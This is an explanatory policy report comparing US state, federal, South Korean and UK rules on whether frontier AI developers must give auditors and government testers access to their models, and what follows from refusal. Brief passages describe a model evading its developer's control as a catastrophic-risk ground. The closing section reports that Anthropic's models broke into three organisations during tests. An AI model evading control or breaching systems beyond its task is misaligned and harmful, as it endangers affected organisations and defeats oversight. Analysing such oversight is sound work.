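The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A developer with no earlier violations that skipped three audits in a row would face at most $7 million. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, a moderately deep audit would cost at least $1 million, so a developer that cared only about money might prefer the fine. Most developers will also care about their reputation and their relations with regulators, which may well matter more than the fine.

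The Act has a daily penalty, but it applies to disclosure statements rather than audits. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement with the emergency management agency and paying a fee. The agency can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file the statement or correct false information in it. The statement mainly covers the company's identity, ownership and contacts. The agency may require further information, so it could perhaps ask for the auditor's name and the date of the last report. The state could then notice a missing audit even if it never received a report.

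The Act has no express process for an auditor to tell the state that it was denied access. The Act sets up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes injury, but refusing an auditor doesn't count as such an incident. Its whistleblower protections cover the developer's own employees who work on the risk of such incidents. The confidentiality terms that the developer may impose could also discourage the auditor from contacting the Attorney General. An auditor could negotiate an exception to those terms before signing, as Apollo Research did in a limited way with OpenAI.

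The developer's safety staff may tell the Attorney General if they reasonably believe that the company has violated the Act, and the company may not retaliate against them or forbid such reports by contract. The state may therefore be more likely to hear about a refused audit from them than from the auditor.

A future federal audit could replace the Illinois one. If the emergency management agency designates a federal law with equivalent or stricter audits, a developer can declare that it will follow that law instead. Failing to meet the federal standard would then violate the Illinois Act, so state penalties would still apply.

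### California and New York

California's governor signed two laws on auditing on 9 September 2026, and neither requires a developer to accept an audit. The first, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), which the state will designate using criteria it must write by 1 January 2028. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for assessing AI safety risks in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

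According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to engage an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California. The law gives IVOs no right of access and sets no penalty for turning one away. The state can suspend or end an IVO's designation, for example over a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity, but it cannot impose a corresponding sanction on the developer.

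The main incentive for audits under SB 813 is their use as evidence in lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer that refused audits would lack this evidence, but the law does not direct courts to count the refusal against the developer.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law must first join a public register. The version in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also requires the auditor to write a scope limitation, which the Illinois Act does not. The report must describe the limitations of the audit, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. Licensed accountants can meet the reporting rules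 by following their own professional standards, provided the report covers the same subjects.

Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and neither has to send it to the state. People can report misconduct by auditors through a state website, but auditors have no equivalent channel for reporting developers. An auditor that hides a developer's refusal can lose its registration and be referred to the Attorney General, after notice and a chance to correct the problem. The law sets no penalty for the developer that refused.

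Together, the two states have most of the parts of a working system. Illinois requires an audit but does not expressly require the auditor to report missing access. California does require the auditor to report it, but the audit itself is not mandatory. AB 1405 appears to cover only audits for compliance with California law, so Illinois reports will not automatically meet its standard. An auditor working in both states could still use the California format for all its reports.

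New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds it very similar to the Illinois Act apart from the audits. The RAISE Act doesn't require audits, so a developer can refuse a private auditor without breaking it. The maximum penalties are the same as in Illinois, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but they apply to failures such as not publishing a framework or not reporting an incident.

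### South Korea's power to enter premises

South Korea lets officials enter a company's premises, a power that Article 92 of the EU AI Act appears to lack. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. The Act does not require an annual audit, but Article 40 lets the ministry investigate when it finds or suspects a breach of certain duties, or when someone reports one. These duties include labelling AI-generated content, managing the risks of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and taking extra care with "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care.

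The ministry can first demand documents or send officials to investigate. If the investigation requires it, the officials may enter the company's offices or other places of business and examine its books, documents and other materials. They need a suspected breach or a complaint, so they cannot make routine visits. It is unclear under the Act whether they could run their own tests on a model while there.

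South Korea's general statute on administrative investigations normally requires officials to give written notice of a visit's purpose and scope at least seven days in advance. They can skip the advance notice if it might lead the company to destroy evidence. A company can ask for a postponement because of a natural disaster or another reason set by decree, and the authority must decide within seven days. Illinois has no formal procedure for postponement.

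The penalties in South Korea's AI Basic Act are much weaker than its power of entry. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which Article 43 imposes for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a required domestic representative, or disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach. Article 43 does not appear to cover refusing to let investigators in. A later amendment could easily add this, so anyone relying on its absence would need to check the current Korean text.

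If the list is complete, the ministry can punish a refusal only indirectly. It would have to establish a breach from other evidence, order the company to correct it, and fine the company if it disobeyed. A company whose refusal hid the only evidence might never receive an order. Someone who used violence or threats against the officials could be prosecuted under ordinary criminal law, but declining the visit by letter involves neither.

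The grace period weakens the system further for now. Before the Act took effect, the ministry announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year, until late January 2027 at the earliest. It also said that during this period it would investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious human rights violations. The legal duties still apply, and officials could still enter a business after a fatal accident, but a company that kept them out would probably not be fined.

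The power to enter premises may be of limited use against foreign developers even after the grace period ends. The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market, but Korean officials cannot enter a laboratory in San Francisco. An American developer's Seoul office may hold contracts and sales records, while the model weights, test results and most of the safety staff are in the United States. The ministry would have to demand documents from there and hope that the company valued its Korean business enough to comply.

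## The FRONTIER Act and other US federal proposals

Most of the laboratories that Korean officials cannot enter are in the United States, where no federal law yet requires a frontier developer to accept a safety audit. The FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act) would require one. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Under the bill, a very large developer that kept a licensed verifier out could owe up to $1 million a day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model, but only because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and refusing access does not by itself count as one.

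### Status of the bill

The only complete version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) dates from 22 July. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), it grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that the sponsors released in June and then split up by committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

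Trahan has since begun to rewrite it. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version that would leave stronger state laws in force, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce this one.

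They would do so in a different Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees interest in frontier safety rules from both parties but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. The July text therefore matters mainly as a design that the next Congress may copy or toughen.

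### Two kinds of check

The bill applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" developers need an annual compliance audit. "Very large" developers also need a continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department.

| | Annual compliance audit | Continuing IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Size over the past 36 months | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending |
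| Main question | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's safeguards good enough? |
| Duty begins (or 90 days after the developer qualifies, if later) | One year after enactment | One year after the first licence for an IVO with room for a client |
| Frequency | Yearly | A report at least every six months |
| First to receive the report | The developer | The developer and the government together |
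| Must the report disclose missing access? | Not expressly | Yes |

The audit requirement closely follows the Illinois one, often word for word, but the auditor's right of access is clearer. That right covers "personnel" and "systems" as well as materials and records, so a developer could not claim that it excludes interviews or a working model. The developer may impose the same security protocols as in Illinois.

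The federal audit is weaker than the Illinois one in one respect. An Illinois auditor checks compliance with the section of the law that contains the right of access, so the auditor would describe withheld records as a deviation. The federal auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own framework. A developer that withheld its training records would break the federal law but might not depart from its framework, so the auditor could leave the refusal out of the list of deviations. The auditor would still have to describe its method and the nature of the information it reviewed, and an attentive official might notice from that description that the training records were missing.

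The IVO has the harder task of judging whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. If a model speeds up drug research but might also help someone make a biological weapon, the IVO must weigh that benefit against the danger that remains after safeguards. It must also consider models that the company uses only internally. It can't make these judgments from the company's published documents, so it depends on access much more than the annual auditor does.

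### Licensing the verifiers

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan describing how it would test, prescribe corrections and keep up with new technology, and which staff and subcontractors it would use. It would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry.

The developer still chooses its IVO from those with a licence, and the bill doesn't stop it from replacing one that asks difficult questions. But the risk of losing its licence gives the IVO a reason to ask them. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the IVO verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. An IVO that wrote only "we did not see this model" might not meet that exception, though it could argue that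 it never verified the model. The IVO would be safer insisting on access or giving up the client.

The bill also removes one reason for IVOs to avoid risky systems, the fear of a ruinous lawsuit that Brundage and colleagues describe. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by its own wilful misconduct.

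The duty to engage an IVO would not take effect immediately. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late August to write the licensing rules. If the first IVO with room for a client got its licence that December, existing very large developers would not have to engage one until December 2028. The duty would never begin if no suitable IVO got a licence.

### What follows when a developer denies access to an IVO

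Suppose an IVO asks for a version of a new model with its safety filters off, and the developer refuses. The bill says the developer must give the IVO "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary, but it doesn't define "timely". A developer could therefore stall for a while before anyone could be sure it had broken the law, whereas an EU access decision sets a date.

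The bill allows the developer to set conditions but lists no grounds for refusing. The conditions must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, a stricter test than the one for annual audits. A developer could probably insist that the IVO test the model on the developer's own machines, since the weights are a trade secret. It would have more trouble justifying a rule that its staff approve every prompt in advance, because that rule protects no obvious secret and would let the staff steer the tests.

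If the two sides can't agree, the IVO must describe any material limitation on scope, access or information in its next report. A senior officer of the IVO signs the report and certifies that it omits nothing material. The Under Secretary receives it at the same time as the developer, so the developer can't withhold it. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. If federal or participating state officials think a redaction is too broad, they can ask the Under Secretary to review it.

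The next report could be nearly six months away. The IVO decides how often to report, so it can file earlier, and it must file within seven days if it learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. Refused access doesn't directly trigger that deadline. But if the developer had heavily modified its model since the last assessment and wouldn't let the IVO see the new version, the IVO might well conclude that its earlier finding no longer held.

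The IVO may also refer the refusal to the US Attorney General and to any state attorneys general who have opted in to receive referrals. Referral is optional, and some IVOs will hesitate to report a paying client. The Act clearly makes the refusal subject to penalties, because its penalty clause lists the access duty by subsection. In Illinois, the equivalent point is open to argument.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Sixty days of refusal could cost $60 million. If the developer refused three separate requests, the government might claim $3 million a day, although the bill is unclear on whether each request counts separately. The government doesn't have to prove intent or negligence, so a technical failure could also count as a violation, but a court could set a low penalty for it.

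For companies this large, $60 million may not be much. A company that only just qualified as very large on revenue would take in about $4.6 million a day, and one with $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million. The second company could cover each day's fine with less than 11 minutes' revenue, and might find that worthwhile if delaying a test let it launch a month earlier.

An injunction is therefore the stronger remedy. The US Attorney General, or a participating state attorney general, could ask a court to order compliance, and a developer that disobeyed would risk being held in contempt. A state could act if the federal government chose not to, for example because an administration was reluctant to sue a favoured company. A case would still take time, and the bill has no fast track for access disputes.

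The Under Secretary can separately require an extra assessment for any of three purposes: to reproduce or validate findings, to check whether the developer has made recommended corrections, or to monitor significant changes in risk, for example after a serious incident or a major change to the model. Refused access is not one of the listed purposes, but the Under Secretary could say that the first IVO's findings needed validating, or point to the change that had prompted the request, and could bring in a different IVO. The second IVO would have the same right of access as the first, so a determined developer could refuse it too, though that would give the attorneys general another violation to pursue.

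A developer may risk less by refusing a request from the government than one from the IVO. Developers and IVOs must show the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General the unredacted report and its supporting materials on request, but the penalty clause doesn't cover the subsection containing that duty. It does cover a subsection about state attorneys general opting in, which a developer could hardly violate. The drafters probably cited the wrong subsection, since some cross-references elsewhere in the bill are also wrong. As the bill is written, the US Attorney General could seek an order to produce the materials but not a daily fine for withholding them.

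Meanwhile, the developer may go on training, using and selling the model. A large developer must register before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model, and it owes $10,000 for each day it does so without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers its identity, ownership and contact details, so a company could file one on time every year and still refuse every verifier.

### How an emergency order works

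To stop a model, the government would have to use a separate power to issue emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that any of these "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill uses the same thresholds of death, injury and damage as Illinois to define a catastrophic risk. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and arise in one of three ways:

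- the model gives help, not publicly available, in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary can issue a narrow order, such as one that blocks one group of users or allows a model to run only with certain safeguards. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified copies of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so the developer couldn't escape the order by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

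The first stage is a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination by the Secretary. The developer must normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard before the order takes effect. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary can act at once but must explain why in writing and give the developer a chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards.

If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, it can last until 15 April, 45 days later. The developer has ten days to apply for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. If the developer applies on 5 March, the Secretary must decide by 4 April, and the order lapses seven days after the decision or on 15 April, whichever is earlier. A developer therefore has a reason to apply quickly. The hearing officer works for the Secretary, so the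 hearing is not yet an independent review.

To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. The final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the order also requires a technical assessment that applies them. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at the time of renewal.

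If the provisional order lapses first, the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. This prevents a series of 45-day orders from becoming a permanent ban without a full finding. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer has met the order's stated conditions or the imminent risk has passed, and must respond within 14 days to a developer's application to lift it.

Except on constitutional grounds, a developer can't challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary has issued a final one. A company could therefore lose 45 days of business to a poorly justified order before a judge examines it. Challenges to the final order go to the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The court may overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Filing the case doesn't suspend the order.

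The penalties for violating an order are far heavier than those for refusing access. They can reach $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates an order faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Congress must be notified of each order within three days. The Secretary has to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so customers might not learn for weeks why a model had become unavailable.

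### Whether refused access could justify an order

The bill doesn't list refused access as a ground for an emergency order, and a refusal may not help to prove the risk either. As with the EU's interim measures, not knowing what a model can do is not evidence of a risk. If the IVO has seen nothing, it and the Secretary may be unable to name which of the three kinds of harm they fear. The order must describe the circumstances that create the risk "with reasonable particularity", and a refusal provides very little detail about, for example, the risk of a biological weapon.

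The Secretary could argue that any frontier model without verified safeguards carries an "imminent catastrophic risk", because the bill defines that term loosely. It means a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to be present today, even if the disaster would come later. But this reading is too broad. It would cover every model whose developer was too small to need an IVO, and every model during the year before the IVO duty began, although the same bill lets those companies operate. A court would probably want evidence about the particular model.

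A refusal would count for more alongside such evidence. For example, an IVO might report in January that a model came close to giving useful help with a nerve agent, and recommend stronger filters. In March the developer might release a more capable version and refuse to let the IVO test the filters. The January report would give the Secretary reason for concern, and the refusal would leave no ordinary way to find out whether the developer had dealt with the problem. This might well be enough for a preliminary determination. A final order would be harder to justify, especially if the developer presented convincing tests of its own at the hearing.

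Granting access could also help a developer get an order lifted when the order rests on other evidence. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary could include a successful IVO test of the new filters. Even the advance notice of an order might persuade a developer to let the IVO in, since it may prefer that to a suspension of its main product. This gives the Secretary some leverage over access, but only where there is already a credible case that the model is dangerous.

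The IVO's emergency referral has the same limitation. An IVO must notify the Secretary within 72 hours of determining that a model's lack of acceptable safeguards poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but it will rarely be able to determine this if the developer has not given it access to the model.

### The June 2026 directive and the exclusivity clause

The US government has already stopped AI models without an inspection law, using an export-control directive in June 2026 to order a suspension affecting two Anthropic models. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. The Commerce Department, which would run the FRONTIER Act, also runs much of the export-control system. The suspension was not a penalty for refusing an inspection, because there was no federal inspection regime at the time.

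A developer in that position has fewer protections than it would have under the bill. Export-control law exempts most such decisions from the ordinary rules on hearings and judicial review. It also has no equivalent of the bill's 45-day limit, and it doesn't require the government to make a new finding every 90 days to keep a restriction in place.

The bill's exclusivity clause would close this route in some cases. Any federal body, including the President, could use only the bill's emergency procedure to limit a developer's work on or use of a frontier model if imminent catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the reason. Any other order imposing such a limit for that reason would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause in the same terms, with no exception for export controls.

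Whether the clause would have blocked the June directive depends on the reason for the directive. If officials feared that the models were about to enable a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion of damage, they would have had to use the emergency procedure. If they mainly wanted to keep a technical lead over a foreign rival, they could still have used export controls. This gives the government an odd incentive to play down the danger, because claiming an imminent catastrophe would restrict officials to the emergency procedure. A court could look past the official reason, but courts are usually reluctant to do so in national security cases.

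The clause would also limit how officials could respond to a refused inspection. They could fine the developer or ask a court to order access, but they could not suspend the model under another law with a lower standard of proof, even if they thought the refusal was hiding an imminent catastrophe.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill: no testing, no deployment

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a simpler rule in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over what the department needed, which could include the model's code, training data, weights and details of its training. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying.

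A developer that refused would therefore be barred from releasing the model, and the government would not have to show that the model was dangerous. The fine for breaking either rule is at least $1 million a day, whereas $1 million is the most a court can impose for a day's violation under the FRONTIER Act.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that stalls can still launch on schedule while the IVO waits, but under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill it delays its own launch. This makes the Hawley-Blumenthal bill a good deterrent to constructive refusal. A developer that capped queries so low that testing took three months would hold up its own launch, at least if the department treated the cap as a failure to take part.

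However, a developer meets this condition by taking part in the tests, even if its model does badly. The bill would not automatically block such a model, so Congress or another agency would need some other power to stop it. It is also unclear whether a developer has taken part once it hands over the material, or only when the department finishes testing. The second reading gives the department time to do its work, but a short-staffed department could then delay a launch for months without having to justify a ban.

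The ban covers only release outside the developer's custody, so it would not stop a company from using an untested model internally. The daily fine for refusing to take part would still apply, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders do cover internal use. A developer might object on constitutional grounds to handing over its weights, and that could limit what either bill compels.

### Arguments over the two designs

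Supporters of the FRONTIER Act mostly praise its flexibility. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the most promising proposal so far because licensed verifiers can change their methods as models change, without waiting for Congress. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, adds that competing verifiers will improve their tests if the government can revoke the licences of those whose work fails. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte stresses in its press release that the spending thresholds spare smaller companies. These are good arguments for using private verifiers, but they don't justify allowing a developer to launch a model it won't show the verifier.

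Even Fathom sees a gap here and wants the government to have more tools for making companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Refused access is a good example of a problem to address early, because it is a warning sign that usually comes before anyone can prove an emergency.

Another objection, raised in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, is that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. It has a channel for reporting serious safety incidents, but a blocked audit does not count as one. This matters most for the annual audit, because the auditor, unlike an IVO, has no express right to refer a violation to the Attorney General. If a developer withholds training records from the auditor, its own engineers may be the only other people who know.

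The case for the Hawley-Blumenthal design is based on distrust of the companies' timetables. When he introduced the bill, Blumenthal argued that AI companies had rushed unsafe products to market without proper testing. Government testers can also use classified knowledge about weapons that a private verifier wouldn't have, and they don't depend on the developer for future business. The main objections are that the Department of Energy would need enough skilled staff to test every covered model before release, and that a store of several companies' weights would be an exceptionally attractive target for spies. Testing on the developers' own machines would reduce the security risk, though the developers might then watch the tests.

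The launch condition seems the better response to refused access itself, because it doesn't require a finding of danger and applies before the public is exposed. It would be safer with a deadline for the government, after which a developer that had given full access could launch. The FRONTIER Act has better rules for what happens after someone finds a serious problem. Congress could combine the two.

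Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would go further than either bill. Her National AI Charter Act framework would require AI companies to hold federal charters and renew them every ten years. The government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). A company that refused an inspector would presumably put its charter at risk, but a renewal decision years away would come too late to affect a model about to be released.

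The most disputed part of the bill is its limits on state law. The July text would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's office named the Illinois audit law among its targets. ARI criticises this part of the bill too. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the June draft the best federal framework yet but thought its much broader limits on state law made it harmful on balance. The bill's limits on states have no delayed start, but its own audits would begin a year after enactment and its IVO assessments later still, so it could stop a state's audits before anything replaced them.

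Trahan's November revisions address two of these complaints. They would preserve state laws that protect the public more strongly, and federal officials could order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards without waiting for an imminent catastrophe. The second change might give the government a proper response when a developer refuses access, if the final text lets officials treat a safeguard as inadequate because the developer has not let anyone test it.

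## Voluntary access: what follows when a developer declines

Until a law such as the FRONTIER Act passes, most outside testing of American frontier models depends on the developer's consent. The UK has relied on consent since November 2023, when it set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model that AISI had not tested. Anthropic faced no legal consequence, and AISI could do little except negotiate.

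### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but only to approved partners, because the model has relaxed safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that AISI did not get the model for testing, although similar US organisations did. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. In June, a minister had told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

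AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of release that nobody outside the US had the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Byrne's letter to de Zoete on 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to the committee's request for a meeting, and was not about access to the model.

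De Zoete's quoted remarks don't make clear whether AISI formally asked for Mythos 5.1 and Anthropic said no, or whether AISI simply learned that the model was for Americans only. Anthropic's reason is also unclear. According to a Greek news report, enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Anthropic said in its launch post that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as soon as possible. This suggests that the US government had some say in who received the model, but it doesn't show that officials told Anthropic to exclude AISI.

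### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The US official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

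A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request very probably happened, but everyone who has confirmed it is anonymous. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not immediately respond to reporters.

There is less evidence about how the companies responded. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* infers from Anthropic's withholding of Mythos 5.1 that the company was following the request. That is plausible if the policy was already in place on 1 September, but no named official or company has confirmed the connection. ITPro links the request to three models launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test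 latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra does not necessarily contradict the US official's claim about "every" model, because the reported policy concerned the order of testing. AISI could still test a model before release, but only if the Americans finished in time. If a developer made a model available three weeks before launch and the US review took 18 days, AISI would have three days left.

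AISI regained at least some access within weeks. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list the others, so it is unclear whether it has now tested Mythos 5.1. Narayan credited conversations with the US government, but warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

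### What AISI could do in response

AISI gets its early access through voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express. A voluntary agreement can set terms for delay or withdrawal, such as a notice period, but AISI has no statutory penalty to enforce them. In the passages the press has quoted, de Zoete doesn't accuse Anthropic of breaking any agreement. He stresses AISI's "trusted relationships" with developers, which is understandable because he will need to ask them for access to future models.

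AISI can ask ministers to raise the matter with the company or with Washington, which seems to have helped in October. It can also test a widely available model after launch using an ordinary customer's access, but by then it is too late to influence the release, and AISI can test only the version with safeguards on. It couldn't have done this with Mythos 5.1, which ordinary customers could not use.

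AISI's other option is publicity. De Zoete's letter told Parliament about the gap, but AISI could also publish a regular list of the major releases it had and had not tested before launch. Businesses could then see which models lacked a government test without waiting for a leak to a newspaper. The list need not blame anyone, since AISI might not have tested a model because it was short of staff. It would still put some pressure on developers, which may make AISI hesitate.

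AISI cannot compel a developer to give access or to explain why it declined. The EU's AI Office could respond to a refusal with a formal access decision and, if the developer still refused, a fine.

### UK proposals for a power of access

The UK government has considered legislation for years without settling on a power to demand access to models. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government agreed in an earlier response to a parliamentary committee that AI needed its own legislation, and promised to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models. It also planned to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. When asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister answered that existing regulators should oversee most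 AI at the point of use (Clark, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

The incidents of summer 2026 made ministers more willing to discuss new laws. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that in September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Such a power could keep a dangerous system away from users, but it wouldn't necessarily let AISI examine it. In his October speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

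A week after the speech, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim as learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the amendment much more broadly. On her reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they didn't comply.

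If Smith is right, this would be the closest the UK has come to a power to inspect frontier developers. She explains that a developer could be covered by the bill as a critical supplier, for example because an energy company uses its model. But an unreleased model has no such customers yet, so the government might struggle to use the power for pre-release testing, which AISI lost in September.

On 18 November, the *Guardrails for growth* (2026) inquiry by Byrne's committee, now the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in UK safeguards. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, delay or prohibit a model's deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control,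 as the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises. The government does not have to accept these recommendations.

The committee acknowledges that companies in the US and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could still make access a condition of doing business in the UK, but some developers might then release their models there later or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. She blames regulatory friction. But developers had no statutory duty to give AISI access, so the UK figure is weak evidence of how many more releases such a duty would delay or prevent.

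Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would legislate to require frontier companies to allow independent evaluation, with "significant penalties" for non-compliance, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). In the UK's most recent statement, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 1 December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham relies on persuasion. He asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also wants an international agreement under which independent experts can check how developers manage their risks.

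### Anthropic's halt of external cyber evaluations

A developer may also suspend access because the tests have become dangerous. In July 2026 Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, and it later lifted the halt. It discussed the halt in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. By then it had disclosed that its models broke into three organisations during tests.

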